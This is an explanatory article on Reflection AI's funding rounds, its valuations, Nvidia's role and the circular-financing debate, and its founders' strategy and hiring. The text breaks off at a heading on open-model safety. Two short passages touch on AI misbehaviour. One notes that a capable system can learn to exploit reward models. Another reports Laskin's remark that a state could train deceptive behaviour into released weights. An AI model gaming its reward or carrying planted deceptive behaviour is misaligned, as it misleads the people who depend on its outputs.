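# Reflection AI's funding rounds under Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou

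## What is Reflection AI, and how did it raise its first $130 million?

Reflection AI is an American AI company that develops open-weight language models and sells the software and services needed to run them. Chief executive Misha Laskin and chief technology officer Ioannis Antonoglou founded it in March 2024 after leaving Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Reflection AI's *Lobbying Registration* (2026), a filing with the US Congress, lists its legal name as Reflection AI, Inc. and its address as Kent Avenue in Brooklyn, New York.

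A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone may download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, even if the training data and code stay private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access by the query.

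The investors who supplied Reflection's first $130 million were backing a plan to build AI that writes software by itself. The company turned to open-weight models later. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, reported the unveiling of its first such model on 5 October 2026, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch dates the release of the weights to 16 October. *Open Intelligence for Everyone* (2025), by Lightspeed, one of the early investors, can mislead readers about the original plan. It bears the date of the March 2025 launch but describes a maker of open-weight models, because Lightspeed updated the text in August 2026, according to an editor's note.

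### The founders

Antonoglou had the longer career at DeepMind. He joined the London start-up in 2012 as its 25th employee and sixth researcher, according to Anthony Wing Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile for the venture firm Sequoia Capital. One of his first jobs was to write a clean, reusable version of the Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play Atari video games. He then worked on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in 2016. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and searched ahead through simulated games. Antonoglou wrote the low-level code that made those networks run fast enough on graphics chips, and later got the system running on Google's first AI chips.

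He stayed with the small team that built AlphaGo's successors, each of which needed less human knowledge than the one before. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, given only the rules. MuZero was not given the rules. It learned how its environment behaved and used that to plan, which let it play Atari games as well.

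Laskin was born in Russia, grew up in Israel and Washington State, and earned a doctorate in physics. According to Kosner, he turned to AI after reading the AlphaGo paper. He took a start-up through the accelerator Y Combinator, then joined Pieter Abbeel's laboratory at Berkeley, where he co-wrote *Decision Transformer*, a paper that treats reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) as sequence prediction. He joined DeepMind's new general agents team in Toronto after interviewing in 2021.

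Laskin and Antonoglou worked together on Gemini, the large language model Google built to compete with ChatGPT. Antonoglou led its reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that can already predict text into a useful assistant. The method needs a score for every answer, but an answer in a chat has no clear result like a win or loss in Go. Engineers therefore train a separate reward model on people's judgements of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Laskin led the training of the reward models, as he explained in Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*.

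Much of this biography comes from the company's investors, who have sometimes exaggerated it. Stephanie Zhan, the Sequoia partner who hosted the interview, introduced Antonoglou as "the creator of AlphaGo". In the same interview, Laskin called him one of AlphaGo's key engineers. Kosner names David Silver as the team's leader.

### How a venture round sets a price

Young private companies raise money from venture capital firms by selling them newly issued shares in successive rounds. The first substantial round is usually the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on, usually for larger sums. In each round, a lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most, though two firms may share the role.

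To sell shares, the company and the lead investor have to agree on what the whole business is worth. The pre-money valuation is its value before the new investment, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the investment. If the pre-money valuation is $40 million and investors put in $10 million, the post-money valuation is $50 million and the new investors own 10/50 of the company, or 20 per cent. Someone who mistook the $40 million for the post-money valuation would calculate a stake of 25 per cent.

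Press reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, which can make consistent figures look contradictory. For Reflection's 2026 round, FutureSearch gives a valuation of $25 billion, while Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives $27.5 billion. FutureSearch labels its figure pre-money, and adding the roughly $2.5 billion the company raised gives Sacra's figure.

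### Founding, financing and launch

Reflection disclosed its early funding a year after its founding, and several later accounts conflate the dates. According to Kosner, the founders left DeepMind and formed the company in March 2024. *Reflection.AI Stock*, a page from Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in unlisted companies, dates the seed financing to 8 May 2024, in two parts of $23.55 million and $1.5 million, and the $105 million Series A to 26 November 2024. The amounts match what the company later disclosed to within $50,000. Sequoia Capital also says it became a partner in 2024.

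The exact days are less certain than the year. DefiLlama, a data site best known for cryptocurrency markets, dates the Series A to 21 November. Its listing of a $6.5 million "Seed 2" on 27 February 2024 deserves little weight, because by Kosner's account the founders had not yet left DeepMind, and the site omits the $25 million seed.

The company operated in stealth, avoiding publicity, for the rest of 2024. Laskin had already discussed Reflection and its plans for AI agents on Sequoia's podcast, so the secrecy was mainly about its financing.

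Reflection AI launched publicly on 7 March 2025. In its launch post, Reflection AI (2025) said it would first build a "superintelligent autonomous coding system", meaning an AI that plans, writes and refines complex software without a programmer directing each step. It would then extend the same methods to all other work done on a computer. The company defined superintelligence in similar terms, as an autonomous system able to do most cognitive work on a computer.

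The launch post gives no funding figures, which came from the press instead. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DeepMind Researchers’ New Startup Aims for Superintelligence* (2025) reported the $130 million total and the split between the two rounds, and said the company was about to announce the funding. PYMNTS's *Reflection AI Raises $130 Million to Build Autonomous Coding Systems* adds that Reflection linked to Bloomberg's article in a LinkedIn post that day. The figures can therefore be treated as company disclosures, even though a news organisation published them. Bloomberg also reported that Reflection already had paying customers in financial services, technology and other sectors with large teams of programmers.

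The funding and the launch became public together, so the date of the news is easily mistaken for the date of the deals. Forge Global's *Startup Trends*, a review of the largest rounds of late 2025, describes the whole $130 million as a seed round that closed in March 2025. Sacra separates the two rounds but places both in that month. Even Lightspeed, which took part in the Series A, now says it co-led a $130 million financing in 2025, although the same page opens by saying that it co-led the Series A, which was $105 million of the total. The dated entries from Nasdaq Private Market are a better guide to the timing.

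### Who invested

Sequoia Capital and CRV, two long-established American venture firms, led the $25 million seed round. Lightspeed Venture Partners and CRV led the $105 million Series A. In *Partnering with Reflection*, its post for the launch, Sequoia called itself the founders' first partner. Lead investors commonly take a board seat, and Nasdaq Private Market lists Zhan of Sequoia and Max Gazor, who was a partner at CRV, as directors of the company.

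Sacra differs from Bloomberg on the Series A, naming Lightspeed and Sequoia as the leads and listing CRV only as a participant. Bloomberg's version is more reliable because it appeared on the day of the launch and the company pointed readers to it. SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025) and the business site Verdict both name the same leads as Bloomberg. But Verdict credits Bloomberg for much of its account, so the press reports are less independent of each other than they seem.

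Bloomberg named LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the smaller backers, along with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. SiliconANGLE wrote that both men and the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia had "reportedly" invested. Nasdaq Private Market lists that arm, NVentures, among Reflection's major investors, so Nvidia had a stake well before it led the $2 billion round of October 2025.

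Four more investors appear in at least two sources each. AIM Research's launch report, *Google DeepMind Veterans Raise $130M to Build AI That Codes Without Humans*, lists SV Angel, an early-stage investment firm, as do Nasdaq Private Market and Sacra. The latter two also list Databricks Ventures, the investment arm of the data company Databricks; Conviction, a venture firm; and Lachy Groom, an individual investor. Sacra places all four in the Series A, but it got that round's lead investors wrong, which is a reason for caution. The amounts each of the smaller backers invested are not public.

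### $555 million or $545 million?

Press reports give two valuations for this early period. SiliconANGLE and Verdict reported $555 million at the launch, and Verdict cited Bloomberg. Seven months later, in a Reuters report on the October 2025 round, Pritam Biswas wrote that Reflection had previously raised $130 million at a valuation of $545 million, citing PitchBook, which sells data on private financings. Reflection gave no valuation in its launch post.

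Biswas treats the $130 million as a single round, but a seed and a Series A sold six months apart would normally have had separate prices. The $545 million and $555 million figures almost certainly both belong to the Series A, the later and much larger sale. If Nasdaq Private Market has the date right, investors had agreed by November 2024 to the valuation that newspapers printed in March 2025.

None of these accounts labels its figure as pre-money or post-money, and the choice affects how much of the company the Series A investors bought for their $105 million:

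| Reported figure | If post-money | If pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| $555 million | $450 million before the round; new investors hold 18.9% | $660 million after the round; new investors hold 15.9% |
| $545 million | $440 million before the round; new investors hold 19.3% | $650 million after the round; new investors hold 16.2% |

The two sources' valuations for the Series A differ by $10 million, or about 2 per cent. One can't be the pre-money figure and the other the post-money figure, because those would be $105 million apart. The difference could come from two ways of counting the shares, for instance with or without some of the options set aside for staff, but that is a guess.

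There is slight evidence that the $555 million is a post-money valuation. Subtracting the $105 million leaves a pre-money valuation of exactly $450 million, and founders and investors tend to negotiate in round numbers. The same subtraction from PitchBook's figure gives $440 million, which they are less likely to have agreed on, so there isn't the same reason to read that figure as post-money. Neither figure can be firmly identified as pre-money or post-money.

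The missing label also affects Biswas's comparison of the $545 million valuation with the $8 billion valuation of October 2025, which Forge Global labels post-money. If the $545 million is also post-money, the company's valuation rose almost fifteenfold between the two rounds. If it is pre-money, the comparable starting figure is $650 million, and the valuation rose a little over twelvefold.

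## Who put in $2 billion in October 2025, and what did they get?

On 9 October 2025, Reflection AI announced that it had raised $2 billion in a round led by Nvidia. *Reflection AI, Backed By Nvidia, Raises $2B In Series B Round* (Martinez-Pogue, 2025) identified the round as the company's Series B. The investors most likely received a quarter of the company, including about a tenth that went to Nvidia for roughly $800 million.

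Only some of those figures come from Reflection. *Ex-DeepMind stars raise $2B for a new US open-source AI giant* (Çıtak, 2025) reproduces the company's post on X from that day, which gives the $2 billion without a valuation. The notice from Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), the law firm that advised Reflection on the deal, also omits the valuation. The $8 billion figure came from the press. Martinez-Pogue attributes it to media reports, and SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025) to The New York Times.

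The $800 million figure for Nvidia's investment also comes from the press. Shopifreaks' *Reflection seeks $2.5B raise at $25B valuation* (2026), a newsletter item from March, says Nvidia put in roughly that much "in a previous round". The Financial Times gave the same figure in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), and Reflection declined to comment on the newspaper's report. Nearly all of the $800 million must have gone into the October 2025 round, because the earlier rounds raised only $130 million in total.

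### How the round doubled in size

Earlier press reports described a smaller deal. The Information's *Reflection AI Targets $1 Billion to Take on Meta, DeepSeek in Open Source* described talks to raise more than $1 billion, and one of its two unnamed sources said Reflection had already raised most of its target. On 9 September 2025 the Financial Times also reported a valuation. Reuters's summary of that report, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $5.5 billion valuation as AI runs hot* (Bhandari, 2025), gave the terms as about $1 billion at a valuation of $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion, including the new investment, with at least $250 million from Nvidia's venture arm.

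| | Reported in September 2025 | October 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $4.5–5.5 billion | $8 billion |
| Pre-money valuation, by subtraction | $3.5–4.5 billion | $6 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 18–22% | 25% |
| Nvidia's investment | At least $250 million | About $800 million |

The October column is based on the $8 billion being post-money. The pre-money valuation, which excludes the new cash, is the better measure of how far the price moved. It rose by between 33 and 71 per cent in a month.

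Nvidia may have supplied more than half of the increase in the round's size. If in September it planned to invest exactly $250 million, it later provided $550 million of the additional $1 billion. The September figures came from unnamed people describing unfinished negotiations, so part of the apparent change could be due to errors in the early reports.

### The investors

WSGR's notice is the best evidence of who invested, because the firm worked on the deal and relayed Reflection's own announcement. It lists seven investors, including Nvidia. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China’s AI Edge* (2025), which quotes from the announcement, lists four more. Open Source For You's *Reflection AI Secures $2B To Challenge OpenAI, Anthropic, And DeepSeek* lists the same eleven and GIC.

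| Investor | Description | Known earlier backer? | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chipmaker; lead investor | Yes, through its venture arm | WSGR |
| Lightspeed | Venture firm | Yes | WSGR |
| Sequoia | Venture firm | Yes | WSGR |
| CRV | Venture firm | Yes | eWeek |
| Disruptive | Investment firm | No | WSGR |
| DST Global | Yuri Milner's investment firm | No | WSGR |
| Citi | Bank | No | WSGR |
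| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | No | WSGR |
| 1789 Capital | Investment firm | No | eWeek |
| B Capital | Venture firm | No | eWeek |
| Eric Yuan | Founder of Zoom | No | eWeek |
| GIC | Singapore's sovereign wealth fund | No | Open Source For You |

Biswas also names 1789 Capital and describes it as backed by Donald Trump Jr., the US president's eldest son. The firm is not in WSGR's notice, but it is in two news reports published the same day. The size of 1789's investment is not public. The investors other than Nvidia put in about $1.2 billion in total, and the reports give no breakdown.

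Reid Hoffman, Alexandr Wang and the other small early backers do not appear in any of these lists. They may have kept their existing shares without buying more.

### What the money bought

The size of the new investors' stake depends on whether the $8 billion includes their $2 billion:

| | If $8 billion is post-money | If $8 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $6 billion | $8 billion |
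| Value after the round | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| All new shares | 25% | 20% |
| Nvidia's $800 million | 10% | 8% |
| Everyone else's $1.2 billion | 15% | 12% |

The $8 billion valuation is probably post-money. According to de Sa-Mota's (2025) summary in *AI Daily*, the New York Times reported that the deal valued Reflection at $8 billion "including the new money". Forge Global also labels the figure post-money, and the Financial Times had quoted a post-money range in September.

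Nvidia's total holding was probably a little over 10 per cent, because its venture arm already owned shares. Even a small early investment could matter. For example, an investor who put $5 million into the Series A at a post-money valuation of $555 million would have owned 0.9 per cent of the company, and about 0.7 per cent after the October round.

The nearly fifteenfold rise in the valuation overstates what the early investors gained on their shares, because $2 billion of the new figure was new cash. Without that cash, the valuation rose from about $550 million to $6 billion, roughly an elevenfold gain. If the Series A investors received 18.9 per cent for their $105 million and bought nothing more, the new shares reduced their stake to 14.2 per cent, worth about $1.1 billion. These figures ignore any other shares Reflection issued between the two rounds, for example to staff.

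Reporters say the valuation rose in seven months, but they count from the launch in March 2025. The two share sales were probably more than ten months apart.

Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which can entitle them to repayment before founders and staff if the company is sold for a low price, so an investor's percentage stake does not fully describe what it bought. News reports on the round do not give such terms or say whether Nvidia received a board seat.

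### Why a chipmaker would fund a model developer

Nvidia depends heavily on a few very large customers. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla accounted for over 40 per cent of its revenue, according to Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025). Several of them design their own AI chips, so Nvidia could lose some of that business.

Open-weight models could give Nvidia more customers. The developer of a closed model runs it in a limited number of data centres and chooses the chips. A bank, hospital group or government that downloads an open-weight model must run it on its own or rented hardware. If the model is good enough to attract thousands of such users, Nvidia has thousands of potential customers who would otherwise have bought access from a large laboratory.

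Shopifreaks says Reflection is central to Nvidia's effort to build a group of open models that run on its chips and compete with Chinese ones. Nvidia was also steering potential customers, including foreign governments, to Reflection, according to *Nvidia-Backed Reflection AI Seeks $2.5 Billion at $25 Billion Valuation*, a summary of press reports by the aggregator Particle.news. This would fit a plan to sell chips to the same governments, but Nvidia might not benefit, because once a model's weights are public it cannot stop users from adapting the model to run on a rival's chips.

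Nvidia could also profit from the shares themselves. At the $25 billion pre-money valuation of Reflection's 2026 round, a 10 per cent stake would have been worth $2.5 billion, about three times what Nvidia paid.

Nvidia could afford to risk $800 million, which was less than 0.4 per cent of the $215.9 billion in revenue it reported for the fiscal year that included the deal. Because it stood to gain from chip sales as well as from the shares, it may have accepted a higher price than a purely financial investor would. But investors in the same round normally pay the same price per share, so DST, Citi and the others probably accepted that price too, although they had no chips to sell.

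### The charge of circular financing

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Commentators were already debating it when Reflection announced its round, because Nvidia had said in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Applied to Reflection, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nvidia buys shares in Reflection for $800 million.
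2. Reflection spends the money on renting Nvidia chips from data-centre companies.
3. The data-centre companies use the rent to pay for those chips and to order more.
4. Nvidia records the orders as revenue. Investors take the revenue as a sign of strong demand, although some of the money was originally Nvidia's.

Reflection's contracts fit this pattern. It agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia's GB300 chips from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion in total. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, observed that Nvidia was on both sides of the trade. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) similarly noted that Nvidia was helping to fund its next generation of customers.

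In July 2026 Reflection signed a second contract, worth more than $1 billion, with the cloud company Nebius (The Next Web, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, 2026). Nvidia had agreed that March to invest $2 billion in Nebius (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal*, 2026), and it has also invested in SpaceX (DW, *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment*, 2026). Nvidia therefore owns shares in Reflection and in both suppliers.

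Critics mainly worry that outsiders may overestimate independent demand for chips, and that if a customer Nvidia has invested in fails, Nvidia could lose both the sales and the value of its stake. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, compares Nvidia's deals with the dot-com boom, when makers of telecoms equipment lent customers the money to buy it. Cisco's and Nortel's customer financing exceeded 10 per cent of their annual revenue just before the crash. Many of the customers then went bankrupt, leaving the manufacturers with bad debts.

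In the Reflection deal, by contrast, Nvidia bought shares instead of making a loan. It can lose the $800 million, and Reflection does not have to repay it. The investment is about 11 per cent of the contracts' combined value of $7.3 billion, so most of the rent will have to come from other investors or from customers.

That percentage holds only if the contracts run to the end. Either Reflection or SpaceX can cancel their agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months. If those three months began in July, Reflection had committed to only about six months of payments, or $900 million, which is close to what Nvidia invested.

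### The reply from Nvidia and its defenders

When analysts questioned the OpenAI deal, Nvidia told the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment for "direct purchases" of Nvidia products, Axios reported. The same assurance would do little to answer the charge about Reflection, because Reflection rents its chips from companies that buy them.

Nvidia made a broader case in a memo to analysts in November 2025, after criticism from the investor Michael Burry. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia argued that its strategic investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI start-ups raised most of their capital from others. Reflection's October round is consistent with the second argument, since about 60 per cent of the money came from investors other than Nvidia.

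The argument about size has weakened. The memo put strategic investments at about $3.7 billion for the quarter and $4.7 billion for the year to date, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes market news. For the full fiscal year, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) counted $17.5 billion in private securities, up from $1.5 billion the year before. The $17.5 billion was about 8 per cent of revenue, not far below the level Kahn gives for Cisco and Nortel, although their financing consisted of loans.

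Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, answered the charge of circular dealmaking again in August 2026, after the company agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre. "We see it differently," she said, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Tries to Defend Against Circular Dealmaking Accusations*. She expected excellent results from the investments, counting the sales they create, the products companies build on Nvidia's platform and the return on the shares. She also argued that if one customer failed, Nvidia could redeploy its computing equipment to others. SpaceX could likewise rent Reflection's chips to someone else, but only while demand for AI computing stayed high.

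Some outside analysts agree with Nvidia. Max Kettner of HSBC told Axios that such investment is "the nature of business", and that a company can stop if it goes too far. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* argues that OpenAI would probably buy Nvidia's equipment anyway, and that demand for AI is real. Reflection too would probably have used Nvidia chips no matter who invested, but without Nvidia's money it might have had less to spend on them. The round reported in September was half the size of the final one, and Nvidia's planned contribution may have been less than a third of what it eventually paid.

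### What would show how much money returned to Nvidia?

The known contracts don't settle the question, because payments to SpaceX began almost nine months after the round. Laskin said in October 2025 that Reflection had already secured a computing cluster, according to Çıtak, who does not name the supplier or give the cost. Some of Nvidia's $800 million may have gone toward that cluster.

The most useful evidence would be Reflection's accounts, with its spending on compute broken down by supplier. Reflection is a private company and does not have to publish them, though listing on a stock exchange would require it to disclose much more. An outsider would also need to know how much of each supplier's income went to Nvidia rather than to electricity, buildings, staff and profit. Nebius is listed on Nasdaq and publishes accounts, but its total spending on chips would not show which orders it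 placed because of Reflection.

According to Axios, SpaceX had bought the chips in its data centre, so Nvidia may have received its money before Reflection paid any rent. In that case, the rent increased Nvidia's sales only if it led SpaceX to order more chips than it otherwise would have.

Nvidia could help by publishing its sales to companies it holds shares in, including sales made through cloud providers. Kahn points out that Nvidia doesn't report many of its investments in its financial filings because it considers each one too small to be material, though together they may be significant.

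## How did the founders justify the money, and whom did they hire?

In March 2025 Laskin and Antonoglou justified funding Reflection by saying that an AI able to write software by itself would open the way to superintelligence. By October they were arguing that the West needed an open model to match the best Chinese ones, and that building it would take a large laboratory's budget. Sequoia Capital, which published several of their longest explanations, was an investor and so had an interest in presenting their plans well.

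### Why start with code?

Reflection AI's launch post, *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), argues that a fully autonomous coding system needs advanced reasoning and the ability to keep improving itself. The company expected those abilities to carry over to other computer work.

Laskin had described the technical problem in his 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital. Language models have breadth, because the internet text they learn from covers a huge range of tasks. They lack depth, by which he meant the reliability to finish a long task. An agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, can go wrong at any step, and the errors accumulate. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through *n* steps is *p* to the power *n*:

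| Chance of success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

At the time of the interview, the best coding agents solved fewer than a fifth of the problems in SWE-bench, a test drawn from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub. Laskin still thought "digital AGI", a system with breadth and depth, might be only three years away.

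Both founders wanted to add the missing depth through reinforcement learning. Antonoglou explained the simplest version in a separate interview, Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, using AlphaGo as an example. The program plays a game against itself, and training then makes the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. Over many games the program gets stronger, and its games become better training data. With a language model, the "moves" are the steps of an attempted task, and either a reward model or the language model itself judges the result.

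Reinforcement learning appeals to a company raising money because the model produces its own training data. Antonoglou expected developers to run out of good human text. With reinforcement learning, he said, they could "exchange compute for intelligence", as his team had done when it gave AlphaZero larger networks and more games.

Code suits this method because a computer can score thousands of attempts by running tests, without human help. Laskin contrasted coding tasks with chat, which has no objective result. Antonoglou expected AI to master digital work before robotics, because developers control the environment where a digital agent practises.

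The argument is weakest where it moves from code to other tasks. The company says in its launch post that similar capabilities will "seamlessly transfer" to them, but it offers no evidence. Laskin told Kosner that reinforcement learning "works like magic" when the reward is clear, as in Go. Most office work has no such reward. Developers can't run a legal brief or a hiring plan against a test suite, so they would need reward models, which a clever system can learn to exploit. A company could therefore solve coding and still lack a way to train its systems for other work.

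Reflection also had competition from the start. Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter, pointed out that Anthropic had released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Kosner writes that by 2026 every major laboratory was combining language models with reinforcement learning. The founders had picked a productive method early, but it didn't set their company apart for long.

### Asimov

Reflection's first product, Asimov, did less than the launch post had promised. The company introduced it in July 2025 to answer engineers' questions about existing software. Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI Launches Asimov* justified this choice by saying that engineers spend most of their time understanding and designing code rather than writing it.

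Asimov uses several small agents, called retrievers, to search large amounts of material for anything relevant to a question. A larger reasoning agent, the combiner, then writes an answer from what they found. The retrievers can search design documents, emails and chat messages as well as code. "A lot of the knowledge is actually stored outside of the codebase," Antonoglou said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025). Senior engineers can tell Asimov to remember a fact about a system, and the customer decides who may edit these shared memories. The agents run inside the customer's cloud account, so the customer keeps control of the data.

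The evidence that Asimov worked well came from Reflection's internal survey, in which developers of large open-source projects liked Asimov's responses to 82 per cent of their prompts, against 63 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they can't be shares of a single head-to-head vote. SiliconANGLE noted that the survey left out OpenAI's models and specialised coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, called the idea promising but unproven, and worried about a system that reads private messages between colleagues.

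Asimov also gave little evidence of Reflection's ability to train models, because the launch version ran on other companies' models. According to Sequoia Capital, Reflection was still training its own. When Turing Post tried to sign up in March 2026, the waiting-list link led to a blog post from October 2025.

### The turn to open models

Both founders have explained why the company changed course, and Antonoglou's reason was technical. Reinforcement learning improves an existing model, called the base model, and the result depends heavily on that model's quality. He told Turing Post that Meta's Llama 4 was not "a particularly strong model", which left Western developers without a powerful open base. Reflection would have to build one, a general agent model rather than one limited to coding.

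Laskin put more weight on customers. Reflection had planned to train on top of other developers' open models, but he told Kosner that the technology it was going to rely on "no longer existed". The best open models were now Chinese, and Kosner adds that a company selling to governments and regulated businesses could not credibly offer a product built on one.

Both accounts date from 2026 and may make the change look more inevitable than it was. The timing fits Antonoglou's version, since Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a month after Reflection's launch. According to Turing Post, openness was not part of Lightspeed's original announcement of its investment.

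The new plan is also in tension with the founders' earlier view. Kosner writes that when they left DeepMind, they thought the returns from larger pre-training runs were shrinking. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Reflection now needed $2 billion largely to do it from scratch. The two positions are compatible if a strong base model is necessary but no longer gives its owner much of an advantage. But Reflection would then be spending heavily to build a model and giving it away.

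Laskin publicly justified the funding in national terms. He called the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "our wake-up call" and warned that without a response, someone other than America would build "the global standard of intelligence", Çıtak reported. The reasoning is that developers build their products on the best model they can download and grow used to its tools and the hardware it runs on. Laskin later described open models to Kosner as Trojan horses for that infrastructure. He added that a state could train deceptive behaviour into the weights.

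Antonoglou made a similar case at a summit for technology executives. Sierra Ventures' summary of the talk, *Ioannis Antonoglou, CTO & Co-Founder, Reflection AI*, presents American open models as technologically and geopolitically necessary. He hoped they would coexist with closed models rather than replace them.

Laskin gave further reasons in an interview the day after the funding announcement. According to TBPN's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), he said that legal and compliance worries kept many companies from using DeepSeek, so an American model of similar quality would find buyers. He expected to gain an edge by designing algorithms around advanced chips that export controls deny to Chinese laboratories. He also argued that OpenAI could not make open models its top priority because it earns its money elsewhere. TBPN's summary garbles several names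 and misidentifies the round's lead investor, so its paraphrases may also contain errors.

Reflection had to pay for all the work that comes before a successful training run. DeepSeek claimed that it trained its R1 model for less than $6 million, eWeek reported, but figures like that usually leave out failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so the claim is weaker evidence against raising so much than it seems. At the $150 million a month Reflection later agreed to pay SpaceX, $2 billion would cover about 13 months of computing and nothing else.

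In its announcement, the company also pressed investors and recruits to act soon. It warned that the window of opportunity for open AI "is closing and this may be the last", according to Adhimi in *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence*.

### What the $2 billion was for

Laskin said Reflection had secured a computing cluster and would release a frontier language model in 2026. The company planned to train it on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Reflection said it had built a system able to train very large mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing mechanism sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. This lets the model store a great deal without using all its parameters for every token.

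The company had tried its methods on autonomous coding and was now applying them to agents in general, according to the post that Çıtak reproduced. Outsiders could not check how well the methods worked, because Reflection had not released a model.

Turing Post reported that Laskin had told TechCrunch the company would publish the weights but keep most of its datasets and its full training pipeline private. Çıtak, by contrast, wrote that Reflection would make its training stack "open for all". Laskin's description was more specific and proved accurate. The October 2026 release of Beam included tools for deploying and customising the model but not the complete training data or pipeline.

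Anyone can download open weights without paying, so Reflection needed something else to sell. Laskin named two groups of customers: large companies building products on the models, and governments developing sovereign AI, meaning systems they run on infrastructure they control. TBPN compares the plan to Red Hat, which built a business on supporting the free operating system Linux. Some customers would want to replace an expensive closed model with a cheaper one, and others would want a model adapted to specialised data that closed models had not been trained on. Reflection would sell them tools for testing and customising models and for building agents.

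Laskin compared a company that uses a closed model to a tenant, whose landlord can raise the rent or restrict what the tenant does. This was his explanation for why companies would pay. He told Kosner that a large bank doesn't "want to rent" its most important intellectual property.

The commercial risk is that a rival could use the same free weights to sell the same services. Reflection would know its own model best, but unlike the rival, it would have paid to train it. Antonoglou cited Chinese laboratories as proof that open models can make money. Turing Post replied that those companies have large domestic platforms and stronger government support.

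Antonoglou also accepted that openness alone would not win users. "People just want to use the best models out there," he said. The business plan therefore depended on Reflection building a model close to the frontier, and in early 2026 the company had put everything else aside to work on it. Antonoglou told Turing Post that applications would follow, but for now it was "all hands on deck." In Turing Post's view, this might be a decent research strategy but was much less obviously a start-up strategy, since rivals were already earning money from their coding agents and improving them as customers used them.

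### The team

Reflection had about 60 employees when it announced the $2 billion, most of them researchers and engineers working on infrastructure, training data and algorithms. It had recruited from DeepMind, OpenAI and other labs, and TBPN mentions a sizeable presence in the UK. The company was already hiring in San Francisco, New York, London and Paris in March 2025, according to Sequoia Capital.

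The best-documented senior recruit is Aakanksha Chowdhery. She led research on PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, and was a lead researcher on Gemini, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers. She spoke at one of its conferences in 2025 about reinforcement learning for autonomous coding. Her background in pre-training complemented the founders' experience in post-training.

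For most of the other staff, the company named projects instead of people. Its October announcement listed PaLM, Gemini, AlphaGo, AlphaCode and ChatGPT. The list doesn't show how much each person contributed, and large teams built most of these systems. The launch post's examples of reinforcement learning are even weaker evidence about the wider team's experience, because Antonoglou had worked on all of them.

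Talent was a large part of the pitch because investors had little else to judge. The company had no model of its own on the market, and its likely pre-money valuation of $6 billion came to about $100 million per employee. Even in March 2026, Turing Post found that Reflection's research page mostly displayed papers its staff had written before they joined.

Experience was also worth paying for because a failed training run can waste months of rented computing, and people who have managed large runs know about problems that never appear in published papers. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that researchers no longer shared their breakthroughs as they once had, which makes hiring them one of the few legitimate ways to learn what they know. He also thought a start-up could move faster than a big laboratory because it has a single focus and no profitable older products to protect. The risk for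 investors is that employees can take their knowledge to a competitor.

The team grew quickly after the round. Lightspeed wrote in August 2026 that the company had assembled more than 100 AI researchers, from Anthropic and Meta as well as DeepMind and OpenAI. FutureSearch put the total staff at around 230 that year, nearly four times the October 2025 figure.

### Are open models safer?

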